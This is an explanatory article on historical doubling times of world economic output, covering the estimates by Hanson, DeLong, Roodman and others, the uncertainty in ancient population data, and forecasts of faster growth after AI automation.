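# Historical doubling times of the world economy and what they imply for growth after superhuman AI

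## What a doubling time measures

The doubling time of the world economy is the number of years that the yearly output of all goods and services takes to double. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, and about every 900 years among farmers. Industry shortened the doubling time step by step, and since the mid-twentieth century it has been roughly 15 to 25 years. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) estimated the figures for foragers and farmers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting periods of steady growth to rough estimates covering two million years.

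On these numbers, the pace of growth has jumped twice, by a factor of about 250 when farming spread and about 60 when industry did. Hanson thinks machines able to do most human mental work might cause another jump. His essay for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, put the next doubling time at between a week and a month. Critics reply that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support such a forecast, or that physical and economic limits would keep growth well below that speed.

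### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the market value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians convert each country's output to a common currency at rates that keep purchasing power constant. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts GWP at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That was twice the figure for 2000, so the latest doubling took 19 years. Because GWP is a total, it doesn't measure how well people live. It doubles if everyone becomes twice as rich, or if the population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before.

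The formula for the doubling time follows from the definition of steady growth. If output grows continuously at a rate g, then after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt), and this equals 2 when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Hence:

doubling time = ln 2 / g

Calculating a doubling time from an annual growth rate r requires first converting r to a continuous rate, g = ln(1 + r). For growth of 3% a year, g is 0.0296 and the doubling time is about 23 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer when growth is slow, but is inaccurate when growth is very fast.

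| Doubling time | Growth per year | Output after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 1.000003 |
| 900 years | 0.08% | 1.0008 |
| 23 years | 3% | 1.03 |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 1.047 |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 100% | 2 |
| 1 month | 409,500% | 4,096 |
| 2 weeks | about 6.7 billion % | about 67 million |

The bottom rows show that when doublings are quick, small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in size. After a year, an economy that doubles every two weeks would be more than 16,000 times as large as one that started at the same size and doubled every month.

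For past centuries, we have only estimates of output at scattered dates, so the doubling time has to be calculated from two of them. It is the number of years between the dates, times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two outputs. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong put world output at $18.5 billion in the year 1 and $58.7 billion in 1500, again in 1990 dollars. That works out to one doubling in 900 years, but such a figure is an average that depends on the period chosen. The doubling time is about 1,070 years for the first thousand years of this period and about 680 for the last five hundred. DeLong's figures show output falling between 1100 and 1300, so those two centuries have no doubling time.

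### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, however large the economy becomes. The doubling time then never changes. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with the size of the economy, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that two economies both need 20 years for their first doubling, and that in the hyperbolic one every later doubling takes half as long as the last:

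| Output, starting from 1 | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

The hyperbolic economy never reaches year 40. Infinitely many doublings fit in before it, and the curve goes to infinity at that date.

Both cases follow from one equation, in which the growth rate equals s times output to the power B, the scale effect. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on output, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, as in the right-hand column of the table. When B is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one, and output becomes infinite later, in year 68. Output becomes infinite at a finite date for any B above 0.

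No real economy can produce infinite output, and a simple example from Roodman shows where the infinity comes from. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in the first generation. It adds an amount equal to its output to each of these stocks, so each grows from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, each stock grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. A generation later, output is 1,764, whereas exponential growth from the same start would have given 1, 4, 16 and 64. Output stays finite because each step takes a generation. It becomes infinite only if the feedback is modelled as continuous, as if new ideas spread the moment someone had them.

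The historical record looks much more like the accelerating pattern than like a single exponential. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list the lengths of successive doublings since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The next doubling had already lasted more than 20 years when the post appeared. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) also concludes that both population and output grew faster than exponentially for most of known history. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth rates in DeLong's data span five orders of magnitude, and a doubling of the economy has multiplied the amount it adds each year by about 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2 under exponential growth. This corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75 in the equation above.

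Doubling times stopped shortening some time after the middle of the twentieth century, and AI Impacts finds that growth has since fallen far behind the older trend. *Hyperbolic growth* nevertheless forecasts that the shortening will resume, and sketches future doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. A list of shrinking doubling times also does not establish a smooth hyperbolic process. Hanson describes the same history as a few long stretches of exponential growth with rare jumps between them, which also produces shorter doubling times over the long run.

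### Why population can stand in for output before 1800

Nobody measured world output in 3000 BCE, so estimates for such dates start from population and rely on a theory about how poor people were.

In a Malthusian economy, extra output supports extra people, and income per person stays near subsistence. CORE Econ's textbook *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* gives an example. On a fixed area of land, 200 farmers would harvest 855 kg of grain each. As their number grows, each has less land and harvests less. If a farmer needs 500 kg to live and replace himself, the population grows until there are 1,500 farmers, each harvesting exactly 500 kg. Now suppose someone breeds a better grain. For a while every farmer harvests more than 500 kg, so more children survive and the population grows until the harvest per farmer falls back to 500 kg. The invention permanently raises the population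 but not the harvest per farmer. Total output is again 500 kg times the number of farmers, so it can be calculated from the population alone.

DeLong (2023) models this in *Yes*, a reply to a critic. In the model, income per head grows at the rate of technical progress minus half the rate of population growth, because more people make resources scarcer. Population grows faster the further income rises above subsistence, reaching 1% a year when income is 40% above it. In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong puts technical progress before 1500 at about 5% a century, which population growth of 10% a century is enough to cancel. Income then stays only about 4% above subsistence, while output grows as fast as population, at roughly 0.1% a year. At that rate output doubles in about 700 years, not far from Hanson's figure for the farming era.

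Incomes in a Malthusian economy can rise and fall for centuries. Rafael Guthmann, whose criticism DeLong was answering, saw three great waves of prosperity and decline over 4,000 years in the share of Europeans living in towns, with no sign of a return to subsistence. DeLong responded by simulating his model with random plagues and good harvests. Chance alone made income per head in the simulation climb for 500 years, crash, and then change little for another 400. Long waves are therefore compatible with the theory, but the simulation does not establish that chance caused the real ones, and DeLong himself thinks that more than chance was involved in Greece and Rome.

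Researchers also disagree about how quickly incomes fell back. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports convergence rates of 2 to 3% a year, ten times faster than earlier estimates. Some of those earlier estimates implied that half of any gain would persist for centuries. DeLong allows that reaching the long run can take 500 years. The more slowly incomes fell back, the less reliable population is as a guide to output at any given date.

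Over the whole agricultural era, changes in income per head add little to the number of doublings. In DeLong's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 900 million in 1800, which is nearly eight doublings. Doubling everyone's income would add one more. Angus Maddison, the best-known compiler of historical income figures, estimated that income per head in western Europe rose from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820, which is less than one and a half doublings. Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* rejects that rise and argues that the average person in the agrarian economies of 1800 was, if anything, worse off than remote ancestors had been.

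The choice does matter over shorter spans. Population grew by a factor of 2.5 between the year 1 and 1500. If income per head was the same at both dates, output doubled about every 1,130 years. If income per head had doubled, output doubled about every 650 years.

Population is a poor stand-in for output after 1800. From 1800 to 2000, population rose sevenfold, while output rose 59-fold in the version of DeLong's series that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods. Population growth alone would suggest a doubling time of about 71 years, but output doubled every 34 years. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rose 43-fold and output 50-fold in the same series. These figures are close partly because DeLong inferred incomes before 1820 from the rate of population growth.

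Two changes broke the link. First, technology began to improve faster than population could grow. DeLong estimates that technology has improved by about 2% a year since 1875, and in his model population would have to grow by 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years, to absorb that progress. World population has never grown nearly that fast. According to Roodman, its growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. That decline reflects the second change, the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall as incomes rise. Richer societies now have fewer children, where Malthus would have expected more, and extra output goes into higher incomes.

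### Whether growth will speed up, and by how much

Forecasts based on this history combine two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether world growth will speed up again, and the second is how fast it would then be.

Economic theory can address whether growth will speed up with little help from ancient history. In today's economy, a firm can reinvest its profits in more machines, but nobody can reinvest output to increase the number of adult workers. If AI could do the work of people, output could buy more labour too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that standard models of growth through research and development would then imply faster-than-exponential growth. This argument depends on machines fully replacing human labour, but not on estimates of output before 1800.

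The forecast of doublings in weeks depends much more directly on the historical figures. It assumes that the next jump will be similar in size to the previous ones, and there have been only two. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt its author knows of to explore a further jump. The forecast is sensitive to small choices, such as the starting doubling time. Dividing today's 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a range of three weeks to three months, while the *IEEE Spectrum* essay gives a week to a month. The essay's range follows from starting at about six years, the doubling time that Hanson's preferred model assigns to industry once its transition is complete. The 2000 revision of his paper puts the next doubling time in weeks. The abstract of a later version puts it in days but says that the record only "weakly suggests" this, which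 is more cautious than some who repeat the number.

One can accept that growth will speed up without accepting that the economy will double in weeks. Explosive growth usually means world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, output would double about every two and a half years, which is roughly seventy times as long as two weeks.

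## How output before 1800 is estimated

Every estimate of world output before 1800 is the product of two other estimates, world population and average output per person. For the last few thousand years, researchers could use fragmentary evidence such as ancient censuses, or studies of how many people a given kind of agriculture can feed, but they had very little to use for earlier dates.

The parts are easiest to see in the series that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together for his statistical work. Before 10,000 BCE he uses three populations that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. From 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE he uses the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and from 1500 onwards mainly Maddison's populations. For income he takes $400 a year, Maddison's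 figure for bare subsistence, at every date up to 10,000 BCE. He then uses Maddison's estimates for the year 1, the year 1000 and from 1500 on, with some revisions for western Europe, and fills the gaps by assuming that income changed in step with population. The doubling times between successive dates come out as follows:

| Period | Population, start to end (millions) | Doubling time of population (years) | Doubling time of output (years) |
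|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BCE | 0.125 to 1 | 233,000 | 233,000 |
| 300,000–25,000 BCE | 1 to 3.34 | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 3.34 to 4 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 15,500 | 14,900 |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 to 7 | 2,060 | 1,970 |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 to 14 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 to 27 | 1,060 | 1,010 |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 to 50 | 1,120 | 1,080 |
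| 1000–500 BCE | 50 to 100 | 500 | 480 |
| 500–200 BCE | 100 to 150 | 510 | 490 |
| 200 BCE–1 CE | 150 to 168 | 1,220 | 1,180 |
| 1–1000 CE | 168 to 265 | 1,520 | 1,630 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 438 | 690 | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 438 to 603 | 430 | 370 |
| 1700–1820 | 603 to 1,042 | 150 | 130 |

From 1 million to 10,000 BCE, population grows from 125,000 to 4 million, which is five doublings, or one every 198,000 years on average. From 5000 BCE to 1820 CE, it doubles every 885 years on average. Both figures are close to the doubling times Hanson got by fitting curves, but neither describes the table very well. Population hardly grows in the five thousand years after 10,000 BCE, although farming was slowly spreading. It doubles about every 500 years between 1000 and 200 BCE, then grows about a third as fast in the first millennium CE.

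### Populations before 10,000 BCE

Deevey multiplied the area where people lived by his estimate of population density. For 300,000 BCE, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people. Hanson (2000) called such figures "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates. The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around 2 million BCE. Kenneth Weiss had estimated about half a million for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, and Hanson assigned this figure to 750,000 BCE.

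The replacement makes little difference to the average doubling time, which is 230,000 years for growth from 10,000 people to 4 million, against 198,000 with Deevey's numbers. But it changes the shape of the curve. Deevey's doubling times shrink from 233,000 years to 158,000 and then 58,000, so growth is already speeding up long before anyone farmed. In Hanson's version they go from 221,000 to 247,000, which looks like steady exponential growth. This is weak evidence that foragers had a constant growth rate, because it depends on a single intermediate point, the one from Weiss.

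When Roodman checked that point, he found what appears to be an arithmetic error. Weiss assumed 34.5 million square kilometres of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, about nineteen times the total he stated. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. It isn't clear which number is wrong. Half a million people on that much land would be 0.014 per square kilometre, close to Deevey's density, so Weiss may have intended the stated total and misprinted the density. If 9.65 million is right, more people were alive in 750,000 BCE than in 10,000 BCE, and the forager economy shrank between those dates.

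Roodman also objects to the genetic figure, which he reports as 20,000. Genes can reveal the size of the breeding population from which people alive today descend, but this excludes groups that left no descendants, so the total population could have been much larger. He still uses Deevey's estimates only because nobody has clearly improved on them, and his preferred fit excludes all data from before 10,000 BCE. AI Impacts knew of Hanson's complaint about the early population figures but thinks its conclusions don't depend on them.

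### One atlas behind many series

The figures after 10,000 BCE are better than the earlier ones, but by less than their neat appearance suggests. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) lists essentially three ways to estimate an ancient population. The first is to work out when the mutations in today's gene pool arose and infer from this how many people lived in each period. The second is to count the bones, tools and pots that people left behind. The third is educated guessing, which is what remains because Newberry considers the genetic method still too crude for this purpose and the archaeological record too patchy for a global total. Some deposits disappear over time, and the amount that survives depends on much besides population.

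Researchers can guess carefully, by adding up regional estimates from specialists and adjusting them for stated reasons, but a poor guess may just be a number chosen to suit a story about the period. McEvedy and Jones estimated the population before 10,000 BCE partly from how densely gorillas live today, and they joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. Newberry adds that politics may have influenced twentieth-century estimates, through fears of overpopulation or the idea that some lands were empty before Europeans arrived.

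Published series mostly agree, and Roodman notes that they rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap. This is weak evidence that they are right, because the compilers copied one another. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from decades earlier. The economist Michael Kremer took their figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 and Deevey's for earlier dates, DeLong took Kremer's, and Hanson and AI Impacts took DeLong's. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his own data. Jean-Noël Biraben, whose series is a partial exception, explained that he had no time to re-examine the documents, so he collected published figures and drew a curve through them into the past. DeLong wrote in 1998 that the closeness of the estimates doesn't mean they are correct.

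Economists nevertheless rely heavily on the atlas, including Daron Acemoğlu and Oded Galor, according to the Long Now Foundation. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries the population figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many of the later ones. The atlas also dates from 1978, so it lacks whatever historians have learned since. Guinnane's criticism concerns individual countries, and their errors can partly cancel in a world total, but not if the guesses are too low or too high nearly everywhere.

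The most widely used modern database is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which researchers in the Netherlands built for studies of climate and land use. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes version 3.2. Its populations before 1950 also come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a book by Massimo Livi-Bacci that seems to copy Biraben. HYDE's makers added many sources for particular countries, and they suspect that the older compilations are a little low for some regions and periods. Version 3.3, released in 2023, extends the series to that year, and Our World in Data (2025) cites it for its long-run population figures. Roodman chose not to use HYDE's populations. Much of HYDE is interpolated between older estimates, which is useful for a climate model, but someone studying growth could mistake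 the interpolated values for extra evidence.

HYDE is especially useful because it gives error ranges for its population estimates. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the uncertainty at 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 10% in 1800, 25% in 1700, 50% in 850 and 75% in the year 1. For 10,000 BCE their text says 95%, but the range they give around their estimate of 4.4 million is from under 10,000 to 8.9 million, which is in effect 100%, the figure Roodman uses. They based these ranges partly on the literature and partly on their own judgement. Their range for the year 1 is 58 to 406 million people, while the published estimates they found run only from 170 to 330 million. The wider range is more believable because so many of the published estimates were copied from one another.

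The sources differ openly on one date, 5000 BCE, for which McEvedy and Jones estimate 5 million people and HYDE estimates 19 million, with a range of 2 to 36 million. DeLong also mentions Kenneth Blaxter, whose figure was about eight times everyone else's. The estimated start of the farming expansion depends on which figure is used. With 5 million, the population's doubling time is 15,500 years between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, then about 990 years until the year 1. With HYDE's figures, the doubling times are 2,400 and 1,400 years, so growth speeds up far less.

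### Working out incomes

DeLong had Maddison's estimates of world income per head back to 1820 and needed to extend them another million years into the past. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, world population grew faster as the world got richer. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 dollars, and the fit was close. DeLong attributed this to Malthus's mechanism and used the relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth.

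DeLong's income figure for the year 1000 can be recalculated from his table. Population grew by 0.09% a year in the century before 1000, 0.19% in the century after, and 0.12% in the century after that. DeLong smoothed his growth rates by averaging three neighbouring periods, which gives 0.13% here. Each percentage point of population growth adds $1,165 to income, so this rate adds $154. Income in his series is about $340 when the population isn't growing, so the total for the year 1000 is $494. Around the year 1, population was growing by 0.055% a year, and the same calculation gives $404.

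So the estimated 22% rise in income per head over the millennium comes entirely from the population figures, without any evidence about what people ate, earned or built. The method in effect counts population twice. Whenever population growth picks up, estimated income per head rises too, so output accelerates more than population. DeLong's output figures before 1820 therefore can't independently confirm a pattern in the population data.

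Roodman rejects the method mainly because DeLong took the relationship from the years between 1820 and 1940, when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions. He doubts that a pattern from the escape applies to the millennia before it. He also found that some of the data points in DeLong's regression are interpolations, and that DeLong matched income in 1800 to population growth over the next fifty years but income in 1960 to population growth over the next five.

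Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates, which allow a rough test of DeLong's method. In Maddison's figures, income per head falls from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in the year 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method produces nearly the reverse, with a large rise in the first thousand years and then little change, from $494 in 1000 to $512 in 1500. This is evidence against DeLong's method only to the extent that Maddison's estimates are reliable, and they also rest on assumptions. According to DeLong, Maddison assumed that from 1500 to 1820 income per head didn't grow in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in western Europe. Newberry prefers DeLong's approach because assuming constant incomes before 1500 largely determines the result.

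Roodman acknowledges that his way of filling the gaps also has a weakness. Because he ties income to population, his series shows income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, is much more confident about incomes, which he thinks had no upward trend before 1800. He considers the Malthusian era better understood than later economic history, because disease and other environmental conditions predict how well people lived. If Clark is right, the disagreement between DeLong and Maddison hardly matters, and estimates of output growth before 1800 depend on the population figures.

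### The adjustment for new goods

Maddison valued past output at recent prices and made no allowance for goods that didn't yet exist. Following the economist William Nordhaus, DeLong thought that this badly understates growth since 1800. He wrote that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but be able to spend it only on goods that people already made before 1800. In some models of growth, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods that people can make. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on goods unknown in 1800. This implied that the range of goods had grown roughly fourfold, so he multiplied the growth in output per head since 1800 by four. He admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without the adjustment.

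The adjustment divides all incomes up to 1800 by four, which lowers estimated income in 1 million BCE to $92 per person a year. It doesn't affect doubling times before 1800, because it reduces all those incomes by the same factor, but it adds two doublings between 1800 and 2000. Over that period, output doubled every 25 years with the adjustment and every 34 years without it. For 1950 to 2000, the figures are 15 and 18 years. Hanson used the adjusted series and AI Impacts the unadjusted one, so their modern doubling times are not quite comparable.

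Roodman points out that the same reasoning applies to earlier centuries, since the quality and variety of goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800. He cannot measure those gains, so he makes no adjustment. This seems the safer choice for comparing eras, because a correction that starts in 1800 raises estimated growth only after that date. Newberry objects that a fair version of DeLong's thought experiment would also replace DeLong's memories with those of someone who grew up around 1800, and that person might not miss modern goods. That is a reasonable point about happiness, but it is a weaker objection to a measure of production.

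### An example: the years 1 to 1000

The first millennium CE shows how much these choices matter over a moderate span:

| Series | Year 1 | Year 1000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, DeLong, income inferred from population growth | $18.5 billion | $35.3 billion | 1,070 |
| Output, DeLong, constant income | $19.5 billion | $30.4 billion | 1,560 |
| Population, McEvedy and Jones, as used by Roodman | 168 million | 265 million | 1,520 |
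| Output, Roodman, with Maddison's incomes | $78.4 billion | $120 billion | 1,630 |
| Population, HYDE 3.2 | 232 million | 323 million | 2,090 |
| Population, HYDE for the year 1, McEvedy and Jones for 1000 | 232 million | 265 million | 5,200 |

The last row combines two sources to show what happens if the older compilers were right about the year 1000 but too low for the year 1. A 38% higher starting population makes the doubling time more than three times as long. Maddison's population figures for Asia in the year 1 also tend to be higher than those of McEvedy and Jones, as Roodman notes.

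HYDE's error ranges allow far more extreme results. If population starts at the bottom of the range in the year 1 and ends at the top in 1000, it grows about tenfold, from 58 to 568 million, and doubles every 300 years. If it starts at the top and ends at the bottom, it falls by more than half, from 406 to 176 million. Nobody thinks either case is likely, but the ranges are so wide that a doubling time of 1,520 years can't support strong conclusions.

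### Which comparisons survive the errors

A doubling time depends on the ratio between two estimates, so an error that inflates both by the same proportion cancels out. If only one is wrong, the effect depends on how many doublings lie between the two dates. A population estimate that is off by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling. Between the years 1 and 1000 there was only about two-thirds of a doubling, so this error either cuts the doubling time to about 600 years or turns growth into decline. The same error hardly matters over the five doublings between 1 million and 10,000 BCE, where it changes the doubling time from 198,000 years to 165,000 or 248,000.

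The contrast between foragers and farmers therefore holds up, at least for averages over whole eras. If Deevey's figure for 1 million BCE was ten times too high, the foragers' doubling time would be 119,000 years, and if it was ten times too low, 590,000 years. Both are more than a hundred times the farmers' 885 years. Using HYDE's much larger population for 5000 BCE lengthens the farmers' doubling time only to about 1,180 years. The exact size of the jump is uncertain. Such errors in Deevey's figure alone mean the ratio could be anywhere from about 130 to 670, whereas Hanson's model puts it at around 250.

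There is also some doubt about what the foragers' average means. Newberry thinks that populations before farming almost certainly rose and fell, so one doubling every 200,000 years would be the net result of many expansions and collapses, and might not describe any actual century well. A genetic study by Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain, which Newberry cites, found that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. That is far below the factor of 250, but the two figures can both be right, because the smaller one compares populations while they were expanding and the larger one includes periods of decline. There is some reason to prefer the smaller number when estimating how much faster a thriving economy grew once it took up farming.

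The evidence that growth sped up between the farming and industrial eras is stronger. Even using the highest estimate in HYDE's range for 1700 (740 million) and the lowest for 1900 (1,561 million), population doubled in under 190 years. That is faster than in any period before 1700 in Roodman's series, even without counting the rise in incomes.

Comparisons within the farming era are much weaker. From 4000 BCE to 1500 CE, the population doubling times in the first table range from 500 to about 1,500 years, and errors within HYDE's uncertainty range could reverse the order of almost any two of them. This makes it hard to settle whether growth was roughly steady throughout the farming era or crept upwards, since the evidence has to come from these centuries. When Roodman lowered or raised all his output figures in line with HYDE's uncertainty, his estimate of the scale effect moved only from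 0.55 to 0.49 or 0.62. However, his test shifts the figures for neighbouring dates in the same direction and by similar proportions, so the growth between them barely changes. An error at only one date, as there may be for 5000 BCE, would distort the growth rates on both sides of it.

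## Hanson's three growth modes

Economists routinely describe growth within a single period, such as the half-century after the Second World War, as exponential. Many have modelled the industrial revolution as a move from one exponential to another. Hanson extended this approach to all of human history, treating it as a sequence of exponentials. Deevey and others had drawn such curves beside graphs of population, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted them formally. Roodman credits him as the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long span.

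The paper went through several versions. Hanson (1998) announced an early result online that June, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In this result, the current growth mode was about a century old and the economy doubled every 15 years. The two tables of results below come from the revision of 3 May 2000, and the abstract of the December 2000 version describes the same two models.

The series has 54 data points from 2 million BCE to 2000 and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. From 10,000 BCE onwards, Hanson used DeLong's preferred estimates, which include the allowance for new goods. The only two earlier points are the ones he substituted for Deevey's.

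### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler model treats the world economy as several economies side by side, each growing at its own constant rate, and adds up their outputs. A large, slow-growing economy dominates at first, but a small, faster-growing one eventually overtakes it, and total growth settles at the faster rate. Hanson chose the sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared differences between the logarithms of modelled and estimated output. Using logarithms means that an error of a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 1950.

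| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size (for reference) | 34 million | 550 million BCE | – | about 16, of brain size |
| Hunters | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 4 times | more than 6.3 |

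The last column compares output at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then.

The first row comes from fossil evidence, not from the fit. Hanson found that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, while brain size relative to body volume to the 2/3 power doubled about every 50 million. These rates imply that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. He included brains because a human economy could not begin until human-sized brains existed, but he acknowledged that brain growth is not obviously growth in output.

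Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which seems only to slow the arrival of industry. In a plain sum of exponentials, a mode that doubles every 15 years would take about a century to grow from 10% to 90% of output as it replaced one that doubles every 860 years. Growth in the historical estimates speeds up over a longer period than that, and the fit with only three terms was visibly much worse.

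### Three exponentials and the CES formula

The second model drops the unnamed term and lets the modes interact. Hanson replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to combine inputs such as labour and machinery. If x is the output of the old mode on its own and y is the output of the new one, total output is:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the exponent a is 1, the formula gives the plain sum of the two modes' outputs. The combined output is less than that sum when a is above 1, and more when a is between 0 and 1. Hanson combined hunting with farming, then combined the result with industry, using a different exponent for each step.

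The exponent also determines how sharp the transition is. Total growth in this formula is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a). If a is large, this weight swings quickly from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as y overtakes x. If a is infinite, the economy switches instantly to whichever mode is larger. If a is close to 0, the weight hardly moves and the transition takes extremely long. (Hanson describes the case of a = 0 as multiplying x by y, so that the growth rates add. As a approaches 0 in the formula he prints, they actually average, but in both cases the transition never finishes.)

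| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

With these exponents, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and industry's takes about 430 years. Hanson nevertheless calls the first transition sharp and the second smooth, because he measures each against the new mode's doubling time. That rise takes less than three doubling times for farming and almost seventy for industry.

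The date for farming rests on the disputed population figure for 5000 BCE, and HYDE's higher estimate would move it earlier.

### Why industry doubles in six years but dominates only in 2020

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. Hanson explains that the economy is still in the middle of a long transition, so its actual growth rate is a mixture of the farming and industrial rates. The formula shows how this works. In 2000, the weight on industry is about 45%. Industry grows at a continuous rate of 11% a year and farming at 0.08%, so the average is 5%, which is a doubling time of 14 years. The same calculation for other dates gives:

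| Year | Weight on industry | Doubling time of total output (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 4% | 147 |
| 1800 | 9% | 62 |
| 1900 | 23% | 27 |
| 2000 | 45% | 14 |
| 2020 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 2100 | 69% | 9 |

The model fits the data well from 1800 to 2000. Its average doubling time over that period is 25.5 years, compared with 25 in the version of DeLong's series that Hanson used.

The industrial term becomes as large as the older one in 2020, but with an exponent of 0.094, the new mode greatly increases output long before the two terms are equal. At the crossover, output is about 1,600 times the size of either term, compared with twice the size in a plain sum. Industry had therefore added more than nine doublings by 2000, even though its term was still the smaller of the two. Hanson acknowledges that this late date rules out a literal reading of the labels, since much of today's economy outside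 farming would have to belong to the "old" mode.

The 6.3 years is thus an extrapolation. The world's doubling time had fallen to about 15 years by the end of the data, and Hanson estimated where it would level off from the shape of the acceleration. The most advanced economies show little sign of doubling every 6.3 years. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Adding the country's population growth in the 1820s, 2.9% a year, still gives less than 5%. Growth per person has also been remarkably steady, which counts against a reply Hanson could make, that the United States is also a mixture of old and new. If it were, its growth should have risen as the new part's share of the economy grew.

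Growth since 2000 also counts against this version of the model. It implies that output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's series output only doubled. The comparison is slightly unfair because his series doesn't account for new goods. Adjusting for them at DeLong's rate, two extra doublings in two centuries, shortens the latest doubling from 19 years to about 16, which is still longer than the 13 or so that the model implies. The older sum of exponentials, with its 15-year doubling time for industry, fits this period better.

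### What the modes might be

Hanson gives the exponents an economic interpretation. Farming substituted for hunting because the two competed for land and labour, and a field under crops is no longer a hunting ground. Industry complemented farming because better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farms. ("Complement" has a looser meaning here than in economics textbooks, where an exponent of 0.094 would still count as mild substitution. Hanson's dividing line is the plain sum.)

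This is plausible, but the exponent for industry could be low for another reason. Industrialisation began in Britain and the Netherlands and reached other countries at different times over the next two centuries. Even if each country had switched abruptly, the world total would have accelerated gradually. We can't tell from a single series for world output whether the modes helped each other or industry spread slowly.

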